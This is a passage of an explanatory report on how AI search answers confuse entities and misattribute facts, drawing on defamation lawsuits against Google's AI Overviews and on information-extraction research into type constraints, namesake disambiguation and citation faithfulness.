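According to PPC Land, Wolf River documented cancelled contracts worth $388,000 in total. In March 2025, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading Google's claims, and a non-profit organisation withdrew from projects worth $174,044, citing lawsuits by the attorney general's office. The company also estimates that it lost about $25 million in sales in 2024, but that figure is much harder to verify because sales can fall for many reasons.

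The main ruling so far was about which court should hear the case and didn't address whether the overviews were defamatory. Google moved the case from state to federal court in June 2025. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that Judge Jeffrey Bryan decided in January 2026 that Google had moved it too late, and the case went back to state court.

### Another man's criminal record

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler, after seeing an AI Overview about him. MacIsaac later sued Google for $1.5 million. According to a Canadian Press report published by the radio station CKOM, he alleged that the overview falsely stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online, and that he was on the national sex offender registry.

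MacIsaac has said the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. If so, this was entity conflation, and an audit might have counted the claims as supported, as with the two Marie Curies.

If the system split news articles into passages, that might explain how it confused two people with the same surname but different first names, though this is only a guess. Articles usually give a person's full name once and then use only the surname, so some passages might have mentioned only "MacIsaac" and a conviction. These passages would have lost context in the same way as Leung and colleagues' passage about "the country".

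Google Canada didn't explain this error. In a statement quoted in The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026), a spokesperson said that when its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context", the company uses those examples to improve them. Google changed the results, and the First Nation apologised to MacIsaac.

*Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that MacIsaac ended the lawsuit on July 29, 2026, and that the notice gave no reason. As a result, no court will decide who was right. The withdrawal doesn't show that his claims were wrong or that Google paid him to settle.

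A more recent American case may involve two people with quite different names. James Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised his attempt to get a confession from Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", although that wasn't in the Wikipedia article. Google may have attributed Hall's sentence to Keene, which would be a relation conflation.

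A judge allowed part of Keene's suit to proceed in September 2026 but has not found that his allegations are true. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint in October, alleging that false overviews continued until at least late September.

### Similar errors before AI Overviews

Google Search mixed people up before it used a language model to write answers. In June 2021, Hristo Georgiev, a software engineer in Switzerland, published a blog post titled *Google turned me into a serial killer*. A search for his name had brought up a knowledge panel, a box that Google fills with facts about a person, place or thing from its Knowledge Graph and other sources. The panel showed his photograph next to the Wikipedia biography of a Bulgarian murderer, also called Hristo Georgiev, who died in 1980. The Wikipedia article didn't contain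 the photograph, so Google's software had evidently matched the picture to the wrong man.

This is an entity conflation, like the one Dong and colleagues found when Google's extraction system treated a Broadway show as a novel. It is also very close to what MacIsaac describes. But the panel only put a photograph beside an accurate biography, while an overview can write new sentences that apply one man's history to another.

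Featured snippets had other kinds of errors. Google creates a featured snippet by copying a passage from a single web page and showing it above the ordinary results. In March 2017, journalists reported that people who asked Google whether Barack Obama was planning a coup got a snippet from a conspiracy website claiming that he was. This was a source error, like the later advice about eating rocks.

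In the same month, the journalist Tom Scocca complained in Gizmodo that Google was telling people that onions caramelise in about five minutes, and citing him for it. He had written an article for Slate to show that recipes giving such short times were wrong, and Google had extracted a time he had quoted in order to reject it. This extraction error lost the attribution, as ReVerb's triple about the earth did.

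A snippet repeats one passage from one page, so it can't state a connection that no page makes. The Munich overviews did, according to the court. Autocomplete comes a little closer, since it can put a company's name next to the word "scam" even if no page does. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2013 that Google was in principle responsible for such suggestions, but generally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court thought an overview went well beyond autocomplete because it answers a question instead of only suggesting one.

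The two features may also work together. Google suggested "scam" to people searching for Verlagshaus24 and, according to Wolf River, "lawsuit" to people searching for Wolf River Electric. A search that combines a company's name with an accusation will probably bring up pages about that accusation, even if they concern other companies. If the model then treats all the pages as being about the company in the query, it will make the kind of error both companies describe.

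### Would a type constraint have helped?

A type constraint would not have caught any of these errors. Companies can be defendants and people can have criminal convictions, so the false statements link the right types of things.

| Case | False statement as a triple | Types | A clue that the statement was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | (Verlagshaus24, bills for, Premium Gold Packages) | Company, service | The cited article was about another company |
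| Wolf River | (Minnesota attorney general, sued, Wolf River Electric) | Official, company | The attorney general's list of parties didn't include Wolf River |
| MacIsaac | (Ashley MacIsaac, convicted of, sexual assault) | Person, crime | The other man shared only his surname |
| Keene | (James Keene, serving, life sentence) | Person, sentence | The Wikipedia article credited with this didn't state it, according to Keene |
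| Georgiev | (photograph, shows, serial killer) | Image, person | The killer had died in 1980 |

Narrower types might have caught one version of the Wolf River error. If a database had listed the company as an installer, a rule that installers aren't lenders could have rejected the overview that placed it among solar lenders. But some companies do both, so the rule would also reject true statements. It would not have caught the versions that only described Wolf River as a solar company.

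Most of the clues in the last column concern whether the page and the answer are about the same person or company. Entity linking is the older remedy for mix-ups of this kind. A date check might have caught the error about Georgiev if the photograph's date had been available to the system.

However, these cases don't show that type constraints would be useless on AI Overviews in general, because type violations could be fairly common in overviews and still almost never reach a court. Lawsuits tend to involve errors that people believed, and no customer would cancel a contract over a statement like "Wolf River was born in the attorney general." In American law, a claim can also fail because the error wasn't believed. PPC Land describes a case in which a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI because the journalist who received the false statement from ChatGPT hadn't believed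 it.

### Harm without a rate

The cases can establish that a mix-up happened and trace its consequences, which an audit can't easily do. Xu and colleagues would count the wrong ticket seller and a false report of a conviction for sexual assault as one unsupported claim each, but only the second is likely to make someone afraid to go on stage, as MacIsaac says he was.

These lawsuits can't show how often such mix-ups happen. After the Munich ruling, Google said that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews provide accurate information, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). That could be true even if every allegation in the lawsuits is true. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over about two years, including suits about chatbots, a tiny number compared with the number of Google searches.

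There are certainly far fewer lawsuits than damaging errors. People can't sue over an error they don't know about, and an overview appears to whoever is searching, not to the person it describes. MacIsaac found out only because the First Nation told him why it was cancelling his concert, and he wondered whether he had lost earlier concerts for the same reason. Suing is also expensive, so most people with a small or unprovable loss probably never try.

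The cases also do not show what share of errors come from mixing people up. Whatever the cause, a false claim that someone is a criminal is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a wrong birthplace. To measure how easily a model confuses people, researchers have to control which pages it reads, as some have done with sets of documents about different people who share a name.

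## Controlled experiments on why facts get mixed up

Hand counts and court cases can suggest why a system mixed facts up, but they rarely prove it. Experimenters can test a suspected cause directly by keeping a sentence or a set of documents the same, changing one thing and seeing whether the answer changes.

### The right types and the wrong person

Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, kept the sentence the same and changed the pair of entities. One of their examples gives 1561 as the year of Edward's birth and also names his parents, John and Mary. An extractor should accept 1561 as Edward's date of birth and reject it as John's. Rosenman and colleagues suspected that models were using a shortcut that accepts both:

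accept (s, r, o) if the sentence mentions r, type(s) ∈ domain(r) and type(o) ∈ range(r)

This shortcut treats matching types as evidence that an answer is right, whereas a type constraint only uses mismatched types to rule answers out.

The shortcut works well on TACRED. Its annotators labelled only some of the pairs in each sentence, and the selection favoured pairs that had a relation. Only 3.46% of the sentences have pairs with different labels, so models seldom saw a relation hold for one pair and fail for another in the same sentence. This probably also explains why the models in "TACRED Revisited" did about as well on sentences that mentioned an extra person as on other sentences, since few test pairs include the wrong person.

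To build a harder test, the researchers ran an extraction model based on SpanBERT over Wikipedia and looked for sentences where it had given two pairs of entities the same relation. They took 100 sentences for each of 30 relations and labelled 10,844 pairs by hand.

| Model | Training | Correct when the pair has the relation | Correct when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | Extraction | 89.7% | 42.5% |
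| KnowBERT | Extraction | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| RoBERTa | Extraction | 82.9% | 65.3% |
| BERT | Extraction | 70.0% | 64.8% |
| SpanBERT | Question answering | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| ALBERT | Question answering | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| BERT | Question answering | 62.9% | 70.9% |

The 42.5% figure is biased against SpanBERT because the researchers chose the sentences by looking for its likely mistakes. The other three extraction models were not used to choose the sentences, but they still accepted 35% to 37% of the false pairs.

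The models in the last three rows had learned to answer questions about a text. To check whether Mark founded a company, the researchers asked them who founded it and what Mark founded. These models rejected more of the false pairs but did worse on TACRED itself. This is mildly encouraging because an answer engine's task is closer to the one these models learned, but even the best of them accepted about a fifth of the false pairs.

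Retraining gives the best evidence about the cause. When the researchers added half of the new examples to TACRED's training data, SpanBERT's accuracy on false pairs in the other half rose from 41.6% to 83.4%. Its accuracy on true pairs fell only from 89.5% to 85.7%, and its TACRED score barely changed. Much of the problem therefore came from the training examples, and the standard test couldn't detect either the problem or the improvement.

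Relying on types can therefore cause relation conflation. A model is especially likely to rely on them where only one relation fits a pair of types, as with a person and a religion in TACRED. The RoBERTa model labeled 38% of 21,284 Wikipedia sentences containing a person and a religion as stating that person's religion. A hand check of 100 of these predictions found that 42 were wrong. A type check on the output would have passed all 42, because the model got the types right.

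Some errors of this kind break a type constraint. In *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025), language models trained on three different extraction datasets still picked relations that held between other entities in the sentence. One sentence reported that Jan Malte, a resident of Bridgehampton, had died in San Francisco. When asked how the two places were related, a model chose "place of death", evidently because of the word "died" alone. A type check would have caught the mistake, because a town can't have a place of death.

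### Two senators called Grundy

Sixteen teams entered the 2007 Web People Search competition, the extraction counterpart of today's tests for entity conflation. Each system received up to 100 top search results for a person's name and had to group the pages by person. *The SemEval-2007 WePS Evaluation* (Artiles, Gonzalo and Sekine, 2007) reports that the 30 test names belonged to an average of 46 different people each, and that the 100 pages for "William Dickson" covered 91 people.

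One of the scores, purity, drops when a system puts different people in the same group:

purity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Cᵢ ∩ Lⱼ|

Here n is the number of pages, Cᵢ the pages in the system's group i, and Lⱼ the pages that are really about person j. If a group contains three pages about the physicist Marie Curie and one about the nurse, its purity is 75%. A second score, inverse purity, drops when a system splits one person's pages between groups.

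The best system had a purity of 0.72, so more than a quarter of the pages were in a group dominated by a different person. Its combined score was 0.78. Putting every page in its own group scored 0.61, higher than nine of the 16 systems. That method did well because so many of the people appeared on only one page.

By the third competition, in 2009 and 2010, systems had to return facts about each person as well as the pages, according to *WePS-3 Evaluation Campaign*. An answer engine has a similar task when a name is ambiguous, but the basic RAG design doesn't require it to sort the pages by person before writing.

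In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested what language models do with such pages. They used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to find entities with the same name, then generated 36,098 questions with a different answer for each entity. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The model received a passage about each man, and a correct answer had to give both men's full names and dates.

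| Type of answer | What it would look like for Grundy | GPT-4 | GPT-4 shown two model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Both sets of dates, each with the right full name | 38.9% | 58.6% |
| Partial | One senator's dates with his full name | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Merged | Both sets of dates for "Senator Grundy" | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| Ambiguous | One set of dates for "Senator Grundy" | 12.0% | 3.4% |
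| None | No dates | 3.1% | 1.2% |

The smallest Llama 2 model gave a merged answer, saying that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. No type constraint would exclude this answer, because it links a person to dates, but a rule about how long people live would.

Without the examples, all five models merged answers at similar rates, between 19% and 23%, although their shares of complete answers ranged from 7% to 39%. When Lee and colleagues gave the models one passage at a time, GPT-4 produced 86% of the words in the correct answers, on average, compared with 63% when it had the passages together. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 80% and 39%. The models could evidently read most of the passages but had trouble with several at once. However, much of the drop came from leaving people out rather than merging them.

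A merged answer isn't always an entity conflation either. "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" could be a clumsy way of listing three judges. The category also excludes the error Ashley MacIsaac alleges, in which one man's full name appears with another man's criminal record. Lee and colleagues read 600 answers and never found two people's answers swapped. But they had put the full Wikipedia title above every passage, which made the people easier to tell apart than in a news passage that gives only a surname.

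These merging rates come from models released in 2023. More recent tests suggest that newer models can tell people apart when given evidence about them. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) includes five pairs of historical people with identical names. All five models failed on every pair when given only the names, which aren't enough to distinguish the people. Given further evidence, one model separated four pairs and declined to judge the fifth. Five pairs are too few to estimate an error rate.

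An agent can't compare people if its search tool shows only one of them. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), AI agents handled requests from a shop's customers. When a lookup returned the wrong customer first and hid the second match, agents changed the wrong person's account. They did this less often when the lookup showed every match. An answer engine could also confuse two people if its search returns only pages about the more famous one.

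### Irrelevant pages and false ones

Real search results can contain several namesakes, false claims and irrelevant pages at once. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built a test called RAMDocs that combines all three. It has 500 ambiguous questions taken from AmbigDocs. Each question comes with an average of 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a correct answer and 1.7 are false or irrelevant. Asked for Michael Jordan's year of birth, a model should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. It should not give 1998, which appears in a false document.

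A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no false one. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%. The same models scored between 41% and 54% on AmbigDocs, which had no deliberately false documents.

Wang and colleagues then varied one thing at a time for Llama 3.3, using 200 questions with two right answers:

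- They kept one document for one answer and raised the number for the other from one to three. The score fell by up to 8%, because the model more often left out the answer with less support.
- They kept one document for each right answer and added up to three that all supported the same false one. The score fell by 46%.

The second result doesn't show that the model misread anything. The researchers made the false documents by replacing the correct name or date with a plausible alternative, so a model that repeated the alternative was reading accurately. In information extraction, this is a source error. A person who knew nothing about the subject might also believe three documents over one.

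Newer models are not necessarily better at resisting false documents. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which search and read before answering, with and without a single misleading document. With the document, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. On 80.4% of the tasks it had solved without the document, it switched to the document's false value. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 72.6%. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 more often abandoned facts learned in training as the share of wrong passages rose, and that they became more confident in their wrong answers.

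Some older results about irrelevant pages no longer hold. In AmbigDocs, adding other search results to the right passages lowered GPT-4's average recall of the answers from 0.63 to 0.51. *VELD-QA* (2026) made a similar comparison for questions about long documents. Each model answered once from only the pages it needed and once from the top three search results.

| Models | Accuracy lost when the three results included every page needed |
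|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude models | 1.9 to 4.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 points |

In 87% of the Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but gave the wrong value. If that value was on the page, the error is a relation conflation, and the extra pages seem to have caused it. The gap between the two versions of the test disappeared for questions about a single chart, where both versions supplied the same page.

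GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost much more when the search missed a page they needed, dropping 35 to 39 points. *IRB* (2026) likewise concludes that the strongest models read reliably once the search has found the right documents. For these models, an engineer would gain more by improving the search than by removing harmless clutter. Better search wouldn't necessarily prevent errors caused by relevant, well-written pages that contain false information.

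### Correct citations and faithful ones

Suppose a model learned in training that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. It writes this from memory, then cites a biography in its prompt that happens to agree. The citation is correct because the biography supports the statement, but Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, would call it unfaithful because the model didn't use the biography to produce the answer. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call answering first and finding a citation afterwards "post-rationalization".

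This does no harm to a reader who only wants to confirm that Curie was born in Warsaw. But the same behavior can cause source misattribution if the model picks a page only because it contains the right words. For example, it might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife for the statement that Berlin is Germany's capital.

Faithful and unfaithful citations can look identical, so Wallat and colleagues tested the habit by planting words:

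1. Command R+, a model built for RAG, answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that statement.

A few stray words don't support a claim, so a model that cites the passage it used should not cite the altered one. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B with questions from the same collection.

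| Where the researchers planted the words | Command R+ cited that passage | Qwen2.5 7B cited that passage |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% | 11% |
| A relevant passage that the first answer hadn't cited | 57% | 14% |
| A passage already cited for something else | 55% | 13% |

Khan and Bhuyan added a control without the planted words, which matters most for the last row. Qwen cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 84% of the time, compared with 100% when the planted words were left out. Both rates are high because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that Qwen already cited. The 13% includes only citations attached to the statement in question.

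The big gap in the middle row has several possible causes. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the planted words, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. Correcting for that would raise Qwen's 14% to roughly 23% at most. The citation format may matter more. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original, while Qwen had to cite exactly one passage per sentence.

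Rates also varied between question sets. Qwen moved its citation for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, but for only 2.9% on a set that used ordinary web text. The web figure is more relevant to answer engines, but Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell whether the passages or the longer answers caused the difference. They also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was slightly worse.

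Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in the test. Once the words are in the altered passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. More importantly, a change in citation shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but doesn't show that it answered from memory. A more direct test would change the fact in the cited passage. If the passage now gave Curie's birthplace as Kraków and the model still answered "Warsaw", citing the same passage, the answer must have come from somewhere else. Neither team ran that test or used a current model.

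Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied parts of its internal state from one run to the other. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", whether the model cited the document depended on whether "Uganda" also appeared in it. Copying the internal state at that word in the question could switch the citation on or off. The state at the answer, "Kampala", had less influence.

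If other models work this way, a page about a different person with the same name would be a likely citation. But name matching can't explain every bad citation. In the Munich case, Google cited a law firm's article that never named the publishers.

### Built documents and real search results

All these researchers chose or built material that was likely to cause errors. Lee and colleagues looked for passages about different entities that shared a run of four to nine words. When they ran an ordinary search with the same questions, the top five results contained only 1.2 of the needed passages on average, although a typical question had about three answers. A model given those results would often get passages about only one Senator Grundy, so it couldn't confuse him with another. The 21% rate for GPT-4 therefore applies only to prompts that are certain to include several namesakes, not to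 searches in general.

Documents built for an experiment can also be too easy. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a Chinese and English test based on RAMDocs, and a method that extracts an answer from each document separately before comparing the answers. The method beat models that read all the documents in one prompt, but a program using only simple rules got a perfect score because the documents followed regular templates. When the researchers made the wording more natural, their method did worse than the single-prompt models.

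The Munich overviews probably drew on a more complicated mix: a warning about another company, genuine complaints about the right one, and a query that already contained the word "scam". Finding out which of these caused the false claims would require repeating the search with the same pages and removing one of the three at a time, which only Google could do.

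## Trials of type constraints and other checks in information extraction

Researchers in information extraction tested many of their remedies by running a system with and without a check. Most of these checks used type constraints. Some deleted a statement that broke a constraint, while others only lowered its score or looked for another reading of the sentence.

### The hard filter

A hard filter deletes every triple whose subject or object has a type that the relation doesn't allow. It would treat these four triples about Marie Curie as follows:

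| Triple | Types the system assigned | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, born in, Pierre) | Person, person | Deletes it | An error disappears |
| (Marie Curie, born in, Paris) | Person, place | Keeps it | An error remains |
| (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), credited to a page that gives no birthplace | Person, place | Keeps it | A true fact keeps its wrong citation |
| (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) | Person, person | Deletes it | A true fact disappears |

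The filter can't detect the wrong citation because it checks only the triple, not the page. In the last row, the name tagger has mistaken Warsaw for a person, and the filter deletes the fact instead of correcting the type. The filter also deletes real errors without correcting them, so after it removes "Pierre", the database has no birthplace for Curie, although the sentence gives one.

### Choosing types and relations together

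In a method called joint inference, the relation can correct the types as well as the other way round. Roth and Yih, in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks* (2004), applied it to news sentences in three steps:

1. One classifier gives each name a probability for every type, and another gives each pair of names a probability for every relation. Neither uses the other's results.
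2. The system rules out any combination of labels that breaks a type constraint. "Works for", for example, must join a person to an organisation.
3. From the remaining combinations, it picks the one with the highest total score:

score = Σ log p(type of each name) + Σ log p(relation of each pair)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. *Global Inference for Entity and Relation Identification via a Linear Programming Formulation*, a longer account by the same researchers, includes a news report in which Milan Ernjakovic is a candidate of the Serb Democratic Party. The first classifier gave his name a probability of 0.36 for location and 0.31 for person. It gave the party's name 0.41 for person and 0.40 for organisation. The second classifier gave "works for" 0.44 and "no relation" 0.26.

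| Ernjakovic | Serb Democratic Party | Relation | Product | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Person | Works for | 0.36 × 0.41 × 0.44 = 0.065 | No |
| Person | Organisation | Works for | 0.31 × 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.055 | Yes |
| Location | Person | None | 0.36 × 0.41 × 0.26 = 0.038 | Yes |

The first row has the most probable label for each item, but a location can't work for a person. The second row is the best allowed combination, so the system corrects both types and keeps the relation. A hard filter using the original types would have deleted a correct relation.

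The full sentence has eight names, which make 56 ordered pairs. With four possible types and six possible relation labels, there are about 10⁴⁸ combinations, far too many to try one by one. Roth and Yih therefore wrote the problem as an integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which each label is either on or off. They let the solver give labels fractional values, which makes the problem much easier to solve. In all the thousands of cases they tried, the best solution had no fractions.

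The same sentence also mentions the Serb Radical Party, and the second classifier wrongly gave Ernjakovic a "works for" relation with that party too. This relation violated the type constraint while he was labelled a location. Once his label was corrected to person, the relation linked a person to an organisation, as the constraint allows, so the error stayed in the output as a relation conflation.

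Roth and Yih tested the method on 1,437 sentences containing 5,336 names. The table compares the two separate classifiers with the same classifiers after joint inference.

| Relation | Precision, separate | Precision, joint | Recall, separate | Recall, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | 51.6% | 72.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Located in | 43.0% | 59.5% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| Killed | 73.6% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
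| Lives in | 61.6% | 68.1% | 39.7% | 41.5% |
| Organisation based in | 84.9% | 90.1% | 36.1% | 36.3% |

The sentences contained 394 true "works for" relations. From the percentages, the separate classifiers must have found about 166 of them and added about 156 false ones. With joint inference, the system found about 159 and added about 59. Joint inference therefore lost roughly 7 correct relations and removed almost 100 false ones, a very good trade for most purposes. But the remaining 59 false relations all satisfied the type constraint, at least with the types the system had assigned.

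These sentences were easier than ordinary text because each contained at least one of the five relations and the system received the boundaries of every name.

A classifier can also learn from types without a rule that constrains its output. In the longer account, Roth and Yih gave the relation classifier the correct type of every name. Adding the constraints still raised its precision on "works for" from 69.4% to 79.2%, so it evidently hadn't learned to apply the rule every time. The constraints helped less when the types were predicted and sometimes wrong. The F-measure for "works for" rose from 51.2% to 53.5%, but for "lives in" it fell from 53.5% to 53.0%.

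Joint inference can also use information from a question. Roth and Yih simulated the question "who killed whom?" by telling the system which sentences described a killing and requiring it to find at least one killer and victim in each. The F-measure for the killing relation rose from 81.7% to 86.2%.

### Types as evidence

A system can also pass on the probability of a type instead of making a firm choice. Suppose a tagger gives Warsaw a 0.48 probability of being a place. With a cut-off of 0.5, the extractor is told only that Warsaw isn't a place. If it receives the 0.48 instead, strong wording such as "was born in" can outweigh the tagger's uncertainty.

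Yaghoobzadeh, Adel and Schütze (2016), in *Noise Mitigation for Neural Entity Typing and Relation Extraction*, compared these options on ten relations in web text. With 102 possible types, even their best typing model ranked a wrong type first for about 15% of entities. Extractors did better when given type probabilities than when given yes-or-no types. The best version, which learned types and relations at the same time, scored 0.66 for the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a system stays precise as it returns more answers. The same extractor without types scored 0.50. The F-measure for "place of death" rose from 36% to 67%.

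In *Distantly-Supervised Long-Tailed Relation Extraction Using Constraint Graphs*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared a hard filter with softer uses of types. They trained extractors by distant supervision on *New York Times* articles, so many of the training sentences had wrong labels. In one of their examples, the sentence "Bill Gates was 19 when he and Paul Allen started Microsoft" can't express the relation "child of", because Microsoft is an organisation.

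| Version | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| No use of types | 34.7% |
| Hard filter in training and testing | 37.0% |
| Types given to the extractor as extra information | 39.4% |
| Constraint graph | 41.7% |

The hard filter helped, but less than giving the extractor the types. Liang and colleagues explain that deleting every sentence that breaks a constraint also removes useful training data.

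A constraint graph links each relation to the types it accepts. For these articles, it had 72 nodes: 53 relation labels and 19 types. "Place of birth" and "place of death" both join a person to a place, so they are connected through those types. A model can then use information from a more common relation to help it identify one with few training examples.

The system then uses the graph to weigh sentences that mention the same two names. Each sentence i gets a score for a relation r:

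scoreᵢ = (match between its wording and r) + (match between its types and the types r accepts)

The weight of sentence i is exp(scoreᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all sentences, so sentences with the wrong types count for less but are still used. For a relation between an ethnic group and the place where it lives, a sentence about reforming Russian society scored 0.695. A sentence about Russian language classes in St. Petersburg scored 0.007, because "Russian" there has the type "language". One about a Russian debate on a treaty scored 0.032, although its types were right. A filter that removed every sentence with the wrong types would have kept the treaty sentence and deleted only the one about language classes.

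The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting results for its baseline. The baseline scores 34.7% in the comparison above but 35.5% in another table, for what should be the same model. The discrepancy is small for the overall score but large for relations with fewer than 100 training examples. For these, the right relation was among the top ten guesses 40% of the time with the constraint graph, compared with 5% for the baseline in one table and 35% in the other.

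The weights were only slightly better than guessing. On human-labeled articles, Liang and colleagues checked how often a sentence that stated the relation got more weight than one that didn't. The constraint graph raised this rate from 52.9% to 57.3%, while random weights would score about 50%. The F-measure on the same articles rose from 60.5% to 66.0%.

The constraint graph also helped less when the language model was better. With Liang and colleagues' older sentence model, adding a graph raised the score from 35.5% to 41.7%. When they replaced that model with BERT, a language model from 2018, the score was 46.1% without a graph and 46.8% with the same kind of graph. The best of three graph designs raised BERT's score to 48.9%. BERT had probably learned from ordinary text much of what the graph contained.

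### Watson and Toronto

IBM's Watson, which won a match on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used types to judge answers. In *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing*, Welty, Murdock and colleagues point out that a filter based on ready-made lists, such as countries or animals, works poorly for the show's clues, because they ask for almost any kind of thing and the most common types cover only a small fraction of them.

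Watson instead used type coercion, described in *Leveraging Community-Built Knowledge for Type Coercion in Question Answering* (Kalyanpur, Murdock and colleagues, 2011). The system first collects possible answers without considering their types, then looks for evidence that each one is of the type the question asks for. The resulting type score is one piece of evidence among others, so a candidate with a low one can still be chosen.

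If a question asks for the city where Marie Curie was born, type coercion should lower the rank of Pierre Curie, but choosing between Warsaw and Paris requires other evidence because both are cities.

The best-known failure came in the same match, when Watson answered "Toronto" to the final clue of one game, in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another named after a battle, and the correct answer was Chicago. A strict rule that the answer must be an American city would have excluded the Canadian Toronto, but Watson used a soft constraint, which allowed Toronto to rank first.

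A program that always took *Jeopardy!* categories literally would reject correct answers to other clues, because the categories are often puns or loose hints. It might not even have excluded "Toronto". Ohio has a small city of that name, so a filter that matched names against a list of American cities could have accepted the answer.

### Checks during NELL's training

NELL, the Carnegie Mellon system that learned from its own output, needed its checks during training, to limit semantic drift. Its remedy was to learn many categories and relations together, an approach called coupled training. Carlson (2010) argues that learning many functions at once in this way improves learning from a small number of labelled examples. Two kinds of constraint connect them:

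- Mutual exclusion prevents one thing from belonging to two incompatible categories. If NELL is already confident that Jamaica is a country, the phrase "flights to Jamaica" can't make it a city.
- Type checking applies to relations. If "mayor of" has to join a person to a city, a pattern that keeps pairing people with companies is probably a bad pattern for that relation.

NELL also combined components that worked in different ways, such as one that read text and one that inferred new facts from stored ones. The design relied on these components making different mistakes. If two components are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong at once only 1% of the time.

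NELL's accuracy still fell sharply over its first 67 days, so these constraints didn't stop all drift. Mutual exclusion works only when the system has a competing category. If it has no category for islands, for example, mutual exclusion can't keep an island out of the list of cities. Type checking relies on categories that the system itself has learned, so a mistake in a category can spread to every relation that uses it.

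### Separating source errors from extraction errors

None of these type checks shows whether a page states the fact credited to it. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) addressed that problem at Google in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They wanted to score websites by the accuracy of their facts without unfairly marking down a site that Google's software had misread.

They explain the method with an invented set of eight pages and five extraction programs, A to E, which look for Barack Obama's nationality.

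| Page | What it states | Programs that extracted "USA" | Programs that extracted "Kenya" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | A, B, C, D | E |
| 2 | USA | A, B, C | |
| 3 | USA | A, C | |
| 4 | USA | A, C | D |
| 5 | Kenya | | A, B, C, D, E |
| 6 | Kenya | D | A, C |
| 7 | Nothing | | C, E |
| 8 | Nothing | | E |

A simple count gives 12 votes to each country. To break the tie, the method first works out what each page states. For each program it uses R, the chance of extracting a triple that the page does state, and Q, the chance of extracting one that it doesn't. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, then

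log-odds that the page states the triple = Σ ln(R/Q) + Σ ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q))

The first sum covers the programs that extracted the triple, and the second covers those that didn't. Only the unreliable program D extracted "USA" from page 6, which adds 0.4. Program A rarely misses anything, so its failure to extract "USA" subtracts 4.6. With the other programs included, the total is −9.4, which makes it almost certain that D misread the page.

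After this step, four pages state "USA" and two state "Kenya". The second step scores each answer by the pages that state it. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page adds ln(10 × 0.6/0.4), or 2.7, to its answer's score. "USA" gets 10.8 and "Kenya" gets 5.4, which gives "USA" a probability of 99.5%. The method then uses these results to re-estimate the reliability of each page and program, and repeats both steps.

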